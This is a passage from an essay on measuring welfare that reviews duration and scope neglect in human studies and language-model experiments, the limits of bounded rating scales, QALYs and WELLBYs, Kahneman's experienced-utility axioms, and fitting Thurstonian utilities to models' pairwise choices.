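- In the short trial, they held one hand in painfully cold water at 14°C for 60 seconds.
- In the long trial, they held the other hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds and then kept it there for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant.

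The men then chose which trial to repeat, and 22 of the 32 chose the long one. Under the additive rule this is a mistake, because the long trial contains all the pain of the short one plus more. A response function can't explain the choice, since the men reported no number. One could defend their choice by saying that a better ending is worth half a minute of milder pain. But then the men are rejecting the additive rule, and a wider scale would not bring their answers into line with it.

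Medical patients show a similar pattern. Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996), in *Patients' Memories of Painful Medical Treatments*, asked 154 people to report their pain every minute during a colonoscopy. The procedures lasted from four minutes to more than an hour. The patients' later judgments of total pain correlated with the worst pain and the pain of the last few minutes, but hardly at all with the length of the procedure.

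A ceiling on the bounded scale the patients used is a possible but poor explanation for these judgments, because the answers varied a great deal from patient to patient and tracked the peak and the ending well. If the scale had enough room to show differences in peak pain, it had enough room to show at least some effect of length.

*Memories of Colonoscopy* (2003), by Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, reports a later trial that added evidence from behaviour. For about half of the 682 patients, doctors left the instrument in place for up to three extra minutes so that the procedure ended with milder discomfort. These patients rated the whole experience as slightly less unpleasant than the others did (4.4 against 4.9 on average) and were somewhat more likely to return for another colonoscopy in later years.

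Ariely and Loewenstein (2000) reply in *When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?* that people leave out duration because they interpret rating questions by the ordinary norms of conversation. Someone who asks how hot it was on holiday wants a typical temperature, not a total for the fortnight. Similarly, a viewer could take a question about how unpleasant a film was to be about its intensity. This is a good objection to the film ratings, but it is weaker against the colonoscopy study, where the researchers asked about total pain, and weaker still against the choice between the two cold-water trials.

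People also give duration some weight when it varies noticeably from one item to the next. Schreiber and Kahneman (2000), in *Determinants of the Remembered Utility of Aversive Sounds*, played people unpleasant noises of different loudness and length. Listeners judged longer noises as worse, but extra seconds made about as much difference to a quiet noise as to a loud one. Under the additive rule, an extra ten seconds should count twice as much when the noise is twice as unpleasant.

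### Scope tests and the adding-up test

The bird survey has its own design problem, because each respondent saw only one number. Kevin Boyle, one of the original team, writes in his foreword to the 2010 edition that this is harder for people than choosing in a shop. Shoppers can see the alternatives side by side, but a respondent who reads about 20,000 birds and no other number has no way to judge whether that is a lot.

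After the study, a panel of economists advising the US government recommended that any survey of this kind should pass a scope test, in which separate groups value a smaller and a larger version of the same good. Many later surveys have passed. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, reviewed the early ones and found that most had detected an effect of scope. Respondents therefore don't usually neglect scope completely, at least when researchers describe the good carefully.

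But a scope test is easy to pass, because it requires only that people pay significantly more for the larger version. With a big enough sample, $88 against $80 would do. Economists who wanted to know whether people pay enough more proposed the adding-up test, which compares a payment for the whole with payments for its parts:

payment(A and B) = payment(A) + payment(B, once A is already in place)

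Suppose someone would pay $60 to clean up one lake, and would pay $20 to clean up a second if told that the first was already clean and that they had paid for it. They should then be willing to pay about $80 to clean up both. This adding-up test allows the second lake to be worth much less than the first, because the $20 already reflects any drop in value. The test is therefore fairer than a demand for linear scaling, since it checks whether a person's valuations are consistent without requiring every lake, or every bird, to count the same.

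Diamond, Hausman and colleagues (1993) applied the adding-up test to valuations of wilderness areas in *Does Contingent Valuation Measure Preferences?*, and the answers failed. Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2015) applied it to a water quality survey that had passed an ordinary scope test. In *An Adding-up Test on Contingent Valuations of River and Lake Quality*, they divided the clean-up into four steps and had separate groups value each one. The payments for the four steps added up to about three times the payment for the whole programme.

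That is what one would expect if each step and the whole programme brought to mind much the same picture of a polluted river. But people also fail adding-up tests when there is no large number to neglect. In *Does Part-Whole Bias Exist?*, Bateman, Munro and colleagues (1997) used real money and vouchers for parts of a restaurant meal, and the values people gave the parts still added up to more than the value they gave the whole. The difference between a main course and a main course with dessert is hard to overlook. Some of the failure may therefore come from a general habit of overvaluing whatever one considers by itself, which would inflate the values of the parts even for someone who understood the numbers perfectly.

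### Valuing the ten-thousandth life less than the first

Someone may also think carefully about the numbers and conclude that each further life saved adds less value than the one before, which makes their valuation concave. If value is the square root of the number of lives saved, for example, saving 10,000 lives is worth 100 times as much as saving one. Such a valuation is consistent, so a flattening curve is not by itself evidence of an error.

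Concern for groups as well as individuals can lead to such a view. The first few thousand survivors of a disaster may keep a language or a town alive, and the next few thousand don't add that benefit again. In the case of the birds, a respondent might care mainly about the security of the species, which none of the three versions threatened. Another might object to companies leaving open pools of oil where animals drown, and think this about equally wrong whether it kills 2,000 birds or 200,000.

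Group concerns can also have the opposite effect. Slovic (2007) points out in *If I Look at the Mass I Will Never Act* that when deaths threaten the survival of a whole people, the last ones may matter more than the first.

Critics of the concave view reply that each of the 10,000 people has as much to lose as any other, and that the order in which we count them is arbitrary, so no particular person is the ten-thousandth. A defender can accept this and say that the curve describes the value of the whole outcome without ranking the people in it.

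That answer makes the value of saving lives depend on how rescues are grouped. On the square-root curve, saving 1,000 people is worth about 32 units, so ten separate rescues of 1,000 are worth about 316. One rescue of 10,000 is worth only 100, although just as many people survive. The defender can avoid this by applying the curve to the total number of lives that anyone ever saves. But then a further 10,000 adds little to a very large total, and the curve is almost straight over so small a range. The valuation therefore becomes nearly additive again, much as Tarsney and Thomas found for views about population size.

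A concave valuation must also be extreme to explain the payments in the bird survey. If value rises as a power of the number of birds, the increase from $80 to $88 implies an exponent of about 0.02. Saving a single bird would then be worth more than three-quarters as much as saving 200,000. Few people would hold that view after thinking about it, unless they valued the net or the regulation rather than the birds.

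In another experiment, people's answers depended on how many people a disease threatened, which should not matter on a concave view. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997) asked how many lives a medical treatment would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when the disease threatened 15,000 people a year and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000.

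If the value of a rescue depends only on how many people it saves, whether linearly or not, the same number should be enough in both cases. The respondents seem to have judged the share of victims saved instead. The answer format did not force them to do this, because they answered in lives and had plenty of room to give larger or smaller numbers.

### Language models

Evidence of neglect in language models is more recent and less clear. Soon after ChatGPT's release, an informal test asked OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo what percentage of revenue a company should spend on a problem affecting some of its staff. The suggested percentage stopped rising once the problem affected more than a quarter of the workforce. But a percentage of revenue is a bounded scale, and no sensible company spends more than a small part of its revenue on one problem. The plateau also disappeared when the tester asked all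 the questions in a single conversation. OpenAI has long since replaced the model, so the test is now mainly of historical interest.

Raiyan (2026), in *Narrative over Numbers*, tested 16 models for the identifiable-victim effect, the tendency to give more to one person the giver knows something about than to a large group described by statistics. In each trial, Raiyan told the model that it had earned $5 and could donate some of it to people in need. The model chose a whole number of dollars from 0 to 5 and then rated its reactions.

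In the experiment on numbers, the models gave an average of $3.29 when one child faced starvation and $2.38 when three million did. The $5 limit can't explain this fall, because the models could have given more than $3.29. When Raiyan helped them picture the larger numbers, for example by comparing 100,000 children to the crowd in a football stadium, they gave somewhat more, but still less than for one child.

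Two features of this experiment make it hard to interpret. The text about one child gave her name and age, while the text about three million gave only a number, so the models could have been responding to the description of a person. Also, $5 buys the same amount of food whether one child is hungry or three million are. An evaluator that considered the larger famine three million times as bad would still have no reason to give more of its $5, since the money would do no more good there.

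Another of Raiyan's experiments deals with the first problem by comparing one sick child with eight at the same level of detail. With every child fully described, the models gave $3.60 for one and $3.59 for eight. With no personal details, they gave $3.33 and $3.13. Naming can't explain these results, and eight children need more treatment than one. This is better evidence of neglect, though a donation of $5 or less is a crude measure of how bad a model considers an outcome.

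The averages also mask large differences between models. The number of victims explained about a third of the variation in donations for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, but none of it for models from IBM and Alibaba. In a separate comparison, several models gave much more to a child with a name and a story than to millions of people described by statistics. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave more to the millions ($3.95) than to the child ($3.27). Two other models gave the full $5 every time, so the limit on the scale could have hidden any preference they had.

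The same comparison has produced mixed results in people. *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (Maier, Wong and Feldman, 2023), a large replication, found no effect on hypothetical donations, so a model that favours the single child may not be reproducing a reliable human tendency.

When Raiyan told the models to think step by step about the situation and the best use of the money, the gap in favour of the single child grew from 0.15 to 0.41 standard deviations. The gap disappeared only when the prompt told them to consider lives saved per dollar and total welfare. Even then, they gave an average of $3.15 to one child and $3.23 to millions of people, so they had not become noticeably more sensitive to number.

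## The view that bounded ratings work if they measure only momentary intensity

On this view, evaluators should rate only how good or bad one person's state is at one moment, and researchers should then multiply that rating by the number of people and the length of time. An evaluator who ignores number and duration may still be a good judge of how much something hurts, and researchers can count the people and days separately.

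Suppose a pain scale runs from 0, for no pain, to 10, and the rater gives one person's pain an 8. The totals are then as follows:

| Outcome | Rating | People × days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people for one day | 8 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| 10,000 people for one day | 8 | 10,000 | 80,000 |
| 1,000 people for ten days | 8 | 10,000 | 80,000 |
| 10,000 people for ten days | 8 | 100,000 | 800,000 |

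The rating is 8 in every row, which is correct here because each person is in the same pain. The totals have no ceiling, because the multiplication happens outside the scale. The scale also needs far less range, since it covers only the difference between mild and severe pain.

*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) similarly recommends asking people separately how long an experience lasted and how intense it was on average, if nobody recorded it at the time. Most of the men in the cold-water experiment could correctly answer a question about how long the two trials lasted, even though most of them chose to repeat the longer one. They knew about the durations but didn't take them into account when choosing, so a formula can include duration for them.

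### Life-year measures

Health economists use this method to compare treatments. To calculate quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), they give each state of health a weight, with 1 for full health and 0 for being dead, and multiply the weight by the years a person spends in that state. If a treatment raises 50 patients from 0.6 to 0.8 for ten years, it gains 0.2 × 50 × 10 = 100 QALYs.

The wellbeing-adjusted life year (WELLBY) applies the same idea to happiness surveys. One WELLBY is a change of one point on a 0–10 scale of life satisfaction, for one person, for one year. A programme that raises the life satisfaction of 200 people by half a point for two years produces 200 WELLBYs. The UK Treasury's guidance on public spending allows officials to value projects this way.

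Neither measure records single moments. The standard British survey question asks people how satisfied they are with their life "nowadays", so the answer summarises some stretch of time. Multiplying it by a year assumes that it applies to the whole year. The answer may also depend on what people remember. Kahneman and colleagues preferred reports made during an experience because such reports avoid memory biases.

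### The theory of total experienced utility

Kahneman and colleagues call the pleasure or pain of a single moment instant utility. A record of instant utility over time is a utility profile, like the curve that Edgeworth's imaginary instrument would trace. They set out three axioms about how the profile of an experience determines its total utility:

- **Neutral time:** adding a period that is neither good nor bad doesn't change the total.
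- **Better moments:** improving any moment never lowers the total.
- **Separability:** replacing one part of an experience with a better part improves the whole, whatever comes before or after it.

They also assume that an hour at a given intensity counts the same whenever it happens, so later hours get no discount. With some technical conditions, they prove that anyone who accepts all this must rank experiences by the integral

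U = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

Here u(t) is the reported intensity at time t, and v is a function that converts reports into values. The value v never falls as the reported intensity rises, and it is zero for a neutral report. The total is Edgeworth's area, calculated from the converted values instead of the raw reports.

The proof divides an experience into equal periods. Given separability, the value of the whole is the sum of the periods' separate contributions. Because adding neutral time changes nothing, one hour of pain followed by four neutral hours is as bad as four neutral hours followed by one hour of the same pain. The same function v must therefore apply to every hour, so two hours at one intensity count twice as much as one hour.

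These axioms require only that the reports show which of two moments is better and which moments are neutral. An 8 needn't mean twice as much as a 4, because v determines how far apart the intensities are. The scale may also have a top and a bottom. The values of v are on a ratio scale, so it makes sense to call one intensity four times another.

A further axiom makes v unnecessary. It implies that easing a pain from 8 to 7 for ten minutes is worth as much as easing one from 4 to 3 for the same time. If this holds across the whole scale, the reports are evenly spaced and a researcher can integrate them directly. The totals in the table above rely on this assumption.

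The basic theorem only ranks experiences. To call one experience ten times as bad as another, we must also assume that the total for two experiences in a row is the sum of their separate totals. Kahneman and colleagues state this as an extra axiom. Adding up welfare across people requires another assumption, because the theorem covers only one person. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, a critical review of the theory, points out that Kahneman made comparability between people explicit only in later work.

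### Calibrating intensity by duration

Duration enters the integral as a plain multiplier, so it can serve as a yardstick for intensity. Suppose someone judges that 5 minutes of a pain they rate 8 is as bad as 20 minutes of a pain they rate 4. The two areas must then be equal:

v(8) × 5 = v(4) × 20, so v(8) = 4 × v(4)

The pain rated 8 is four times as intense as the pain rated 4, not twice. Multiplying the raw ratings by the minutes gives 40 for the first pain and 80 for the second, so the milder pain looks twice as bad, although the person considers the two equally bad.

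More judgments of this kind fill in the rest of the scale. If the same person thinks 20 minutes at 4 is as bad as 60 minutes at 2, then v(4) is three times v(2), and v(8) is twelve times v(2). We can check this by asking them how many minutes at 2 would be as bad as 5 minutes at 8. They should say 60. If they say 30, no single function v fits all their judgments.

Health economists often set QALY weights with a similar question, called the time trade-off. If someone considers ten years with an illness as good as seven years in full health, the illness gets a weight of 0.7.

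The same reasoning applies to mixtures of pleasure and pain. If two hours of drinking lead to a ten-hour hangover, the episode is good on balance only if the pleasure is on average more than five times as intense as the discomfort. Kahneman and colleagues suspect that neglecting how long the pleasure and discomfort last is why some addicts don't regret their addiction.

Duration neglect could also spoil the calibration if people made the judgments from memory. In unpublished experiments that Kahneman and colleagues describe, most people who judged descriptions of painful episodes one by one based their judgments on the peak and the ending. But when people chose between descriptions of the short and long cold-water trials, they almost always picked the short one. People answering calibration questions also compare two episodes whose durations they are told, so there is some reason to trust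 their answers.

However, calibration assumes that a pain's badness is proportional to its duration, so it can't be used to show this. A partial test is to multiply both durations by ten. Someone who equates 5 minutes at 8 with 20 minutes at 4 should also equate 50 minutes at 8 with 200 minutes at 4. If they don't, for example because they think long pains wear a person down, then the ratio between the two intensities depends on the durations compared, and there is no particular reason to set it at 4.

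### Order and adaptation

Separability looks doubtful at first because the order of events affects how much people enjoy them. Mitrouchev gives the example of John, who plays football and then has a beer. He rates the football 6 and the beer 7, for a total of 13. If he drinks the beer first, he rates it only 5, and running around afterwards feels so unpleasant that he rates the football −3, for a total of 2.

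Mitrouchev considers this a problem for separability, but John's ratings changed along with the order. The axiom would fail only if a 6 and a 7 made a different total when the 7 came first. Kahneman and colleagues anticipate such cases and reply that their theory adds up feelings, not events. Whether a strenuous walk or a book is better in the afternoon depends on whether one spent the morning playing tennis or at a computer, and the afternoon's ratings should already reflect that.

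This answer keeps the axiom but makes the method more laborious. Researchers can't use one standard intensity for "playing football" in every case, because the intensity depends on what came before. Mitrouchev suggests applying separability only to episodes far enough apart in time that they don't affect each other. The theorem doesn't need this restriction, but it would help anyone who wants to reuse old ratings.

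Adaptation causes a similar difficulty within a single episode. In the cold-water experiment, 21 of the 32 men reported a clear drop in pain as the water warmed, from an average of 8.5 after 60 seconds to 4.4 after 90 seconds, on a scale from 0 to 14. Multiplying 8.5 by the last 30 seconds gives 255. If the pain fell steadily, the correct total is about 194, so a single early rating overstates the pain in that period by nearly a third. An early rating can also understate the total, since viewers' discomfort tended to rise during the unpleasant film clips. Researchers can correct this by taking several ratings over time, for example by having a beeper prompt people during the day.

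A more basic objection is that people may care about the order of feelings. If two lives contain the same moments in opposite orders, many people would prefer the one that gets better, but the integral is the same for both. Part of this preference may come from hope and good memories, which are also feelings and already count in the moments when people have them. Someone who still prefers the improving life after allowing for those feelings rejects separability, and no recalibration of the scale can meet that objection.

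Kahneman came to doubt that people want good momentary feelings most, saying in a 2018 interview quoted by Mitrouchev that they care more about being satisfied with the story they tell about their lives. This weakens the case for the integral as a complete measure of welfare. But the 1997 theory was meant only for cases where someone has already decided that experience is the relevant standard, and that decision is much easier to justify for severe pain than for a whole life.

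### What a 10 means

Multiplying ratings by the number of people and the length of time makes sense only if the ratings have a fixed meaning. If pain or happiness has no logical limit, it is unclear what a 10 refers to, or why two people should mean the same thing by it.

Plant takes a 10 to mean the realistic limit of feeling, and he bases this on how people communicate. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that speakers usually try to be understood and rely on shared expectations to do it. The economist Thomas Schelling showed that people who can't talk to each other can coordinate by choosing whatever option stands out. When he asked students where and when they would meet a stranger in New York, the most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Station.

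Plant thinks survey respondents are in a similar position. Nobody has told them exactly what the numbers mean, so they must guess how others use the scale. Equal steps stand out because people know them from rulers and thermometers. The realistic extremes of feeling stand out as endpoints because everyone has some idea of where they lie. If respondents choose both, their ratings are linear and comparable, and 7 out of 10 means 70 per cent of the way from the least to the most happiness people actually have.

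Respondents don't have to agree exactly on where the top of the scale is, because if some place it a little too high and others a little too low, the differences average out in a large sample. A bias that a whole group shares remains, however large the sample. Dutch and Albanian men, for example, probably have different heights in mind when they call someone "very tall", because the Dutch are taller on average. Plant expects less of this bias in ratings of feelings, given people's shared biology.

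The argument shows how sensible respondents would use the scale, but Plant accepts that it doesn't prove people use it that way. It also works better for everyday happiness than for extreme pain. Few people know from experience what the worst pains are like, so respondents are less likely to agree on what the top of a pain scale means. Someone who passes a kidney stone may discover that the pain they used to rate 10 was far below the limit.

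Accounting for duration can't recover differences in intensity that the ratings failed to record. The function v gives every 10 the same value, so if one pain rated 10 is five times as intense as another, the formula treats them as equally intense. A researcher could instead ask how many minutes of the lesser pain would be as bad as one minute of the greater. The answer can distinguish the two pains because the number of minutes has no upper limit, but this comparison doesn't use the bounded rating.

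### How far reported scales depart from linearity

Plant reviews several older studies which suggest that people use rating scales roughly linearly. Oswald asked people to mark their height on a line from "very short" to "very tall", and the marks rose almost in a straight line with measured height. Van Praag asked people to place six labels from "very bad" to "very good" on a scale from 1 to 1,000, and they spaced the labels about evenly.

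Plant finds a third piece of evidence in a study that asked people about their mood twice, a week apart. The two answers differed by about the same amount whether people were happy or unhappy. Plant argues that if each point near the top of the scale covered far more happiness than a point lower down, ordinary ups and downs would hardly change the answers of very happy people. But this follows only if moods fluctuate by the same absolute amount at every level. If happier people have proportionally larger swings, a logarithmic scale would also produce equal differences between the two answers.

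Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, made the most systematic attempt to measure the departure from linearity. They summarise it in one number, C, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between neighbouring answers divided by the largest value that standard deviation could take. When all the gaps are equal, C is 0. When a single gap accounts for the whole range, C is 1. They estimated C in four ways with 1,268 participants in the United Kingdom:

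| Method | What participants did | C |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Half rated their life satisfaction normally, and half were told to treat the scale as linear | 0.105 |
| Height | Rated their height from 0 to 10, and later gave it in feet and inches | 0.111 |
| Weight | Rated their weight from 0 to 10, and later gave it in stone | 0.151 |
| Sliders | Moved sliders to show how far apart the answers were for them | 0.105 |

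In the instruction experiment, researchers randomly chose which participants to instruct to use the scale linearly, so both groups should have been about equally satisfied with their lives. If the instructed group complied, a difference between the groups' answers shows how people use the scale without that instruction. In the slider task, 42 per cent of participants said their use of the scale was exactly linear.

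Kaiser and Lepinteur call the departures mild. They consider values of C up to 0.15 plausible and values above 0.30 unlikely, because four very different methods would then all have to err in the same direction. But the methods produced curves of different shapes. In the instruction experiment, the steps at the bottom of the scale were slightly wider than those above them, while in the height ratings the widest steps were at the top.

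Even a mild departure from equal spacing, as measured by C, can change ratios a lot. On a 0–10 scale, a C of 0.15 means that the gaps have a standard deviation of 45 per cent of the average gap. Suppose each step from 0 to 4 is half the average size, each step from 4 to 8 is one and a half times the average, and the last two steps are average. C is then 0.149, which counts as plausible. But a rating of 4 represents 2 average steps and a rating of 8 represents 8, so the 8 stands for four times as much as the 4, as in the worked example with 5 and 20 minutes.

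Published research shows the same contrast between direction and size. Kaiser and Lepinteur reran the analyses in 72 economics papers on wellbeing and looked for the mildest change in spacing that would reverse each result. A plausible change could reverse the direction of the effect for 18 per cent of the 28,513 estimates. If extreme changes are also allowed, the figure rises to about 60 per cent. Statistically significant results were much harder to reverse.

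Relative sizes were much less robust. Economists often use these surveys to estimate how much extra income would make up for losing a job, and plausible changes in spacing could alter that figure by a factor of ten. In their 2026 revision of *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur raised the share of reversible directions to about 25 per cent, and again concluded that directions are mostly robust but relative magnitudes are not. These are worst cases, because the researchers searched for the spacing that changed the results most. Still, WELLBY calculations depend on magnitudes, because they compare large gains for a few people with small gains for many.

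The height and weight tests also cover a narrow range. The tallest adults are rarely one and a half times as tall as the shortest, whereas the worst pains may be many times as intense as mild ones. People could therefore rate height linearly and still compress their ratings of pain. Weight varies more than height, and its ratings were the least linear of the four, although one comparison proves little.

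### Comparability between people and over time

Even perfectly linear ratings would give wrong totals if people used scales of different lengths. Some of the colonoscopy data suggest that the scales don't differ greatly. An observer in the room estimated 53 patients' discomfort every minute, and the average of the observer's peak and final estimates had a correlation of 0.71 with the patients' own later ratings. Such a high correlation would be unlikely if each patient used a scale of their own.

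Researchers also test comparability by asking people in different countries to rate the same short description of someone's life. According to Plant, correcting for differences in these ratings moved European countries' average satisfaction by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. Denmark dropped from first place to third, but the change was too small to make a satisfied country look miserable. Some of the correction may be a mistake, because people who rate the same description differently may simply disagree about how good that life is.

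People might also change their own scale over time. Suppose Sam rates his happiness 8, has a serious accident, and two years later answers 8 again. If he has adapted and is as happy as before, the ratings are right. But if he is less happy and has lowered his idea of a 10, multiplying his ratings by the years misses the loss.

Plant favours adaptation as the usual explanation, because people's ratings recover fully after some events, such as bereavement, but only partly after others, such as unemployment. If rescaling were a general habit, he would expect a full recovery after every event. He also cites a study of about 75,000 survey responses, in which about 6,000 people said their life had improved or worsened while their ratings moved the other way. Even if rescaling caused all of these contradictions, it would not change the direction of any effect in the study.

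### Using a learned estimator

A developer could build the same division of labour into software. A neural network would read a description of one person's situation and output an intensity from 0 to 10, and ordinary code would multiply that figure by the number of people and the duration. Doubling the number of people or the duration would exactly double the total. The network would never have to represent a million people, so large numbers couldn't push its output into the flat part of a sigmoid. Anyone who doubted a total could inspect the three factors separately.

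Multiplying a rating also multiplies its error. Suppose 10,000 people are in pain with an average intensity of 4, for a true total of 40,000 per day. If the network rated each person separately, with independent errors of about 2 points, most of the errors would cancel and the total would typically be off by only about 200. If it rates one typical person 2 points too high and the code applies that figure to everyone, the total is off by 20,000. Errors in the three factors also compound. If intensity, number and duration are each 20 per cent too high, the total is 73 per cent too high.

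Small errors near zero can be the most damaging, because most events don't affect most people in the world. A sigmoid never outputs exactly 0. With an input of −8 and a scale up to 10, it gives about 0.0034. Across eight billion unaffected people, that adds up to about 27 million points a day, more than the 10 million for a million people in the worst pain on the scale. The code therefore needs a separate rule for who is affected at all, or an output that can be exactly zero.

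Averaging the ratings before converting them causes another error. Suppose 500 people have a pain of 8 and another 500 have none, so the average rating is 4. If an 8 is four times as intense as a 4, the total pain equals that of 2,000 people at 4, but the code would count only 1,000. The code should convert each rating with v before averaging.

The developer also has to keep the number of people out of the network's intensity estimate. If the description mentions 1,000 victims and the network raises its rating from 4 to 6 in response, the total counts the number twice. Hiding the number from the network prevents this but also hides real effects, such as the extra grief of someone whose whole village has died. Duration needs different treatment because people adapt. The network should estimate the intensity of each stage of an illness, and the code should add up the stages.

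A pain scale also scores a painless death as zero. Counting the loss requires comparing the life that ended with the good and bad moments the person would otherwise have had, which takes a scale with a neutral point and positive values above it. QALYs allow this comparison by setting death at 0 and giving positive weights to states better than death.

Multiplying each intensity rating by the number of people and the duration fixes how much number and duration count before the network has rated anything. This helps someone who already accepts the additive rule and wants consistent totals. But the totals would rise just as steeply if the network could not distinguish between large numbers, so they are not evidence of how an evaluator would weigh 10,000 people against 1,000. To find that out, a researcher has to let the evaluator compare whole outcomes.

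## The view that utilities fitted to choices avoid the bound

Researchers can measure how an evaluator values whole outcomes without using a rating scale. They can ask which of two outcomes is better, repeat the question for many pairs, and use the pattern of choices to work out a number for each outcome, called its fitted utility. Fitted utilities have no maximum, so even if the set already includes relief for a million people, relief for a billion can still get a higher number.

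The psychologist Louis Thurstone, who developed the method in the 1920s, thought it also avoided differences in how people use words. In *The Measurement of Value*, he observes that people judging how good a sample of handwriting is must put its excellence into words, and that they vary greatly in their use of superlatives. People who only pick the better of two samples don't face this problem. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) argues similarly for using choices with language models, because models struggle to apply an absolute scale consistently and comparisons need no shared calibration. Researchers can also present each pair of options in both orders to offset any tendency to favour the first.

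### The Thurstonian model

Evaluators don't always give the same answer when they compare the same two options, and Thurstone used this inconsistency to measure how far apart the options are in value. If someone prefers A to B 99 times out of 100 but prefers C to D only 60 times, the difference in value between A and B is probably larger for that person than the difference between C and D.

Thurstone's 1927 paper, *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, assumes that the impression an item makes varies from one occasion to the next. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, apply the same idea to language models. Each outcome has a utility that varies around an average, following a normal distribution, and the evaluator picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The probability of choosing x over y is then

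P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

- μ_x and μ_y are the average utilities of the two outcomes, which researchers report as the fitted utilities.
- σ_x and σ_y are the spreads (standard deviations) of the two utilities, so a large σ means that the evaluator's valuation of that outcome varies a lot.
- The square root is the spread of the difference between the two utilities, provided they vary independently.
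- Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. It is 0.5 at 0, 0.84 at 1 and 0.98 at 2.

If x has an average of 2, y has an average of 1, and both have a spread of 1, the evaluator chooses x about 76 per cent of the time. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) presents this formula alongside the Bradley–Terry model, which replaces Φ with the logistic curve and has no separate spread for each option.

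### Fitting the numbers

Researchers know the choices but not the values of μ and σ, so they look for the values that best predict the choices:

1. They decide which pairs to ask about. *How AI Systems Think About Education*, a 2026 study of language models' views on schooling, used all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios. A set of 500 outcomes has 124,750 pairs, so Mazeika and colleagues started with a random selection. They then added pairs whose fitted utilities were close together and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons.
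2. They ask about each pair and record how often the evaluator chooses each option. *How AI Systems Think About Education* asked about every pair ten times, which took 102,960 questions.
3. They give each outcome a provisional μ and σ and use the formula to predict the share of choices for each pair.
4. They adjust the values to bring the predictions closer to the actual shares. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which looks for the values that make the observed answers most probable. Tsukida and Gupta (2011), in *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data*, also describe least-squares and Bayesian methods.
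5. They repeat the third and fourth steps until further adjustments no longer help.

Suppose all spreads are 1, and an evaluator prefers A to B in 76 per cent of answers and B to C in 76 per cent. The formula puts A one unit above B and B one unit above C, and predicts that the evaluator will prefer A to C 92 per cent of the time. If the actual figure is only 80 per cent, the direct comparison puts A 1.2 units above C, which contradicts the total of 2 from the other comparisons. A least-squares fit to all three comparisons would place neighbouring outcomes 0.73 units apart.

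Thurstone argues in *The Measurement of Psychological Value* that this kind of agreement is essential, and that nothing counts as a measurement unless the distance between any two items on the scale matches the result of comparing them directly, within measurement error. Researchers often use weaker checks. Mazeika and colleagues, for example, reduced each choice share to a win or loss and counted how many the fitted utilities predicted correctly. Any other numbers in the same order would have scored equally well, so this accuracy doesn't show whether the distances between the utilities are correct.

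Even a check that uses the full shares can mislead. Revelle warns users of his fitting program that 100 random orderings produce a nearly perfect fit. In random orderings, every item ranks above every other about half the time, which is what a model predicts if it gives all the items roughly the same utility.

### The ETHICS utility model

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the ETHICS benchmark to test language models' knowledge of moral concepts. Part of the benchmark was an early attempt to learn utilities for language models from comparisons. Workers wrote pairs of scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant they would be for the person involved. In one pair, someone eats an apple that turns out to be sour in one scenario and a laundry detergent pod in the other. Other workers re-ranked the scenarios, and the researchers discarded those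 with substantial disagreement, which left about 23,000 pairs.

The researchers then trained models such as BERT to read one scenario at a time and output a single number. The training data recorded only which scenario in each pair should get the higher number. To test a model, they computed a number for each scenario separately and counted how many pairs were in the right order.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose not to train the models on ratings, saying that a coarse numerical scale would make it hard to label scenarios that are almost equally good, and that utilities have no natural zero or unit for a rating to match. Their test also did not measure how far apart two utilities were, so a model could pass whether it scored the detergent pod as a little worse than the sour apple or a thousand times worse.

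### The arbitrary zero and unit

A Thurstonian fit leaves the same freedom. Suppose three outcomes have fitted utilities of 1, 2 and 4. Adding 10 to each gives 11, 12 and 14 and leaves every predicted choice the same, because the formula depends only on differences between utilities. But the third outcome goes from being twice as good as the second to about 1.17 times as good. Doubling every μ and every σ also leaves the predictions unchanged, so *Moment estimation in paired comparison models with a growing number of subjects* (2025) sets σ to 1.

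The ratio of two fitted utilities is therefore not meaningful by itself. Ratios between gaps are safer, since in both versions of the example the gap between the second and third outcomes is twice the gap between the first and second. If the researcher includes "nothing happens" among the outcomes, its utility can serve as the zero, and the ratio of two utilities measured from that zero does not depend on the unit.

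But ratios of fitted utilities require both a zero and a scale on which equal gaps stand for equal amounts of value. *Better than nothing: on defining the valence of a life* points out that choosing a zero isn't enough for measures of lifetime well-being either.

A recent example comes from research on whether language models have something like pleasure and pain. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, describes how Ren and colleagues fitted utilities to models' choices between past conversations and located a zero point to separate good experiences from bad. The Center for AI Safety's summary of the results, *AI Wellbeing*, lists creative work at +1.32 and legal tasks at +0.13. If the zero is right, both are good experiences for the models, but showing that creative work is ten times as good as legal tasks would take further evidence.

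In a Thurstonian fit, the sizes of the gaps between utilities depend on assumptions about noise. Buchanan and Foster show this in their analysis of the softmax rule. As the temperature falls to zero, the randomness in a language model's choices disappears, and the choices then reveal only the order of the utilities, not how far apart they are.

### When the larger number always wins

This causes trouble when outcomes differ only in extent, because nearly everyone agrees that relieving more people is better. Suppose a researcher asks about relief for 10, 100 and 1,000 people and the evaluator always chooses the larger number. The formula never predicts a probability of exactly 1, so moving the three utilities further apart always brings the predictions closer to the data, and the best-fitting gaps are infinite.

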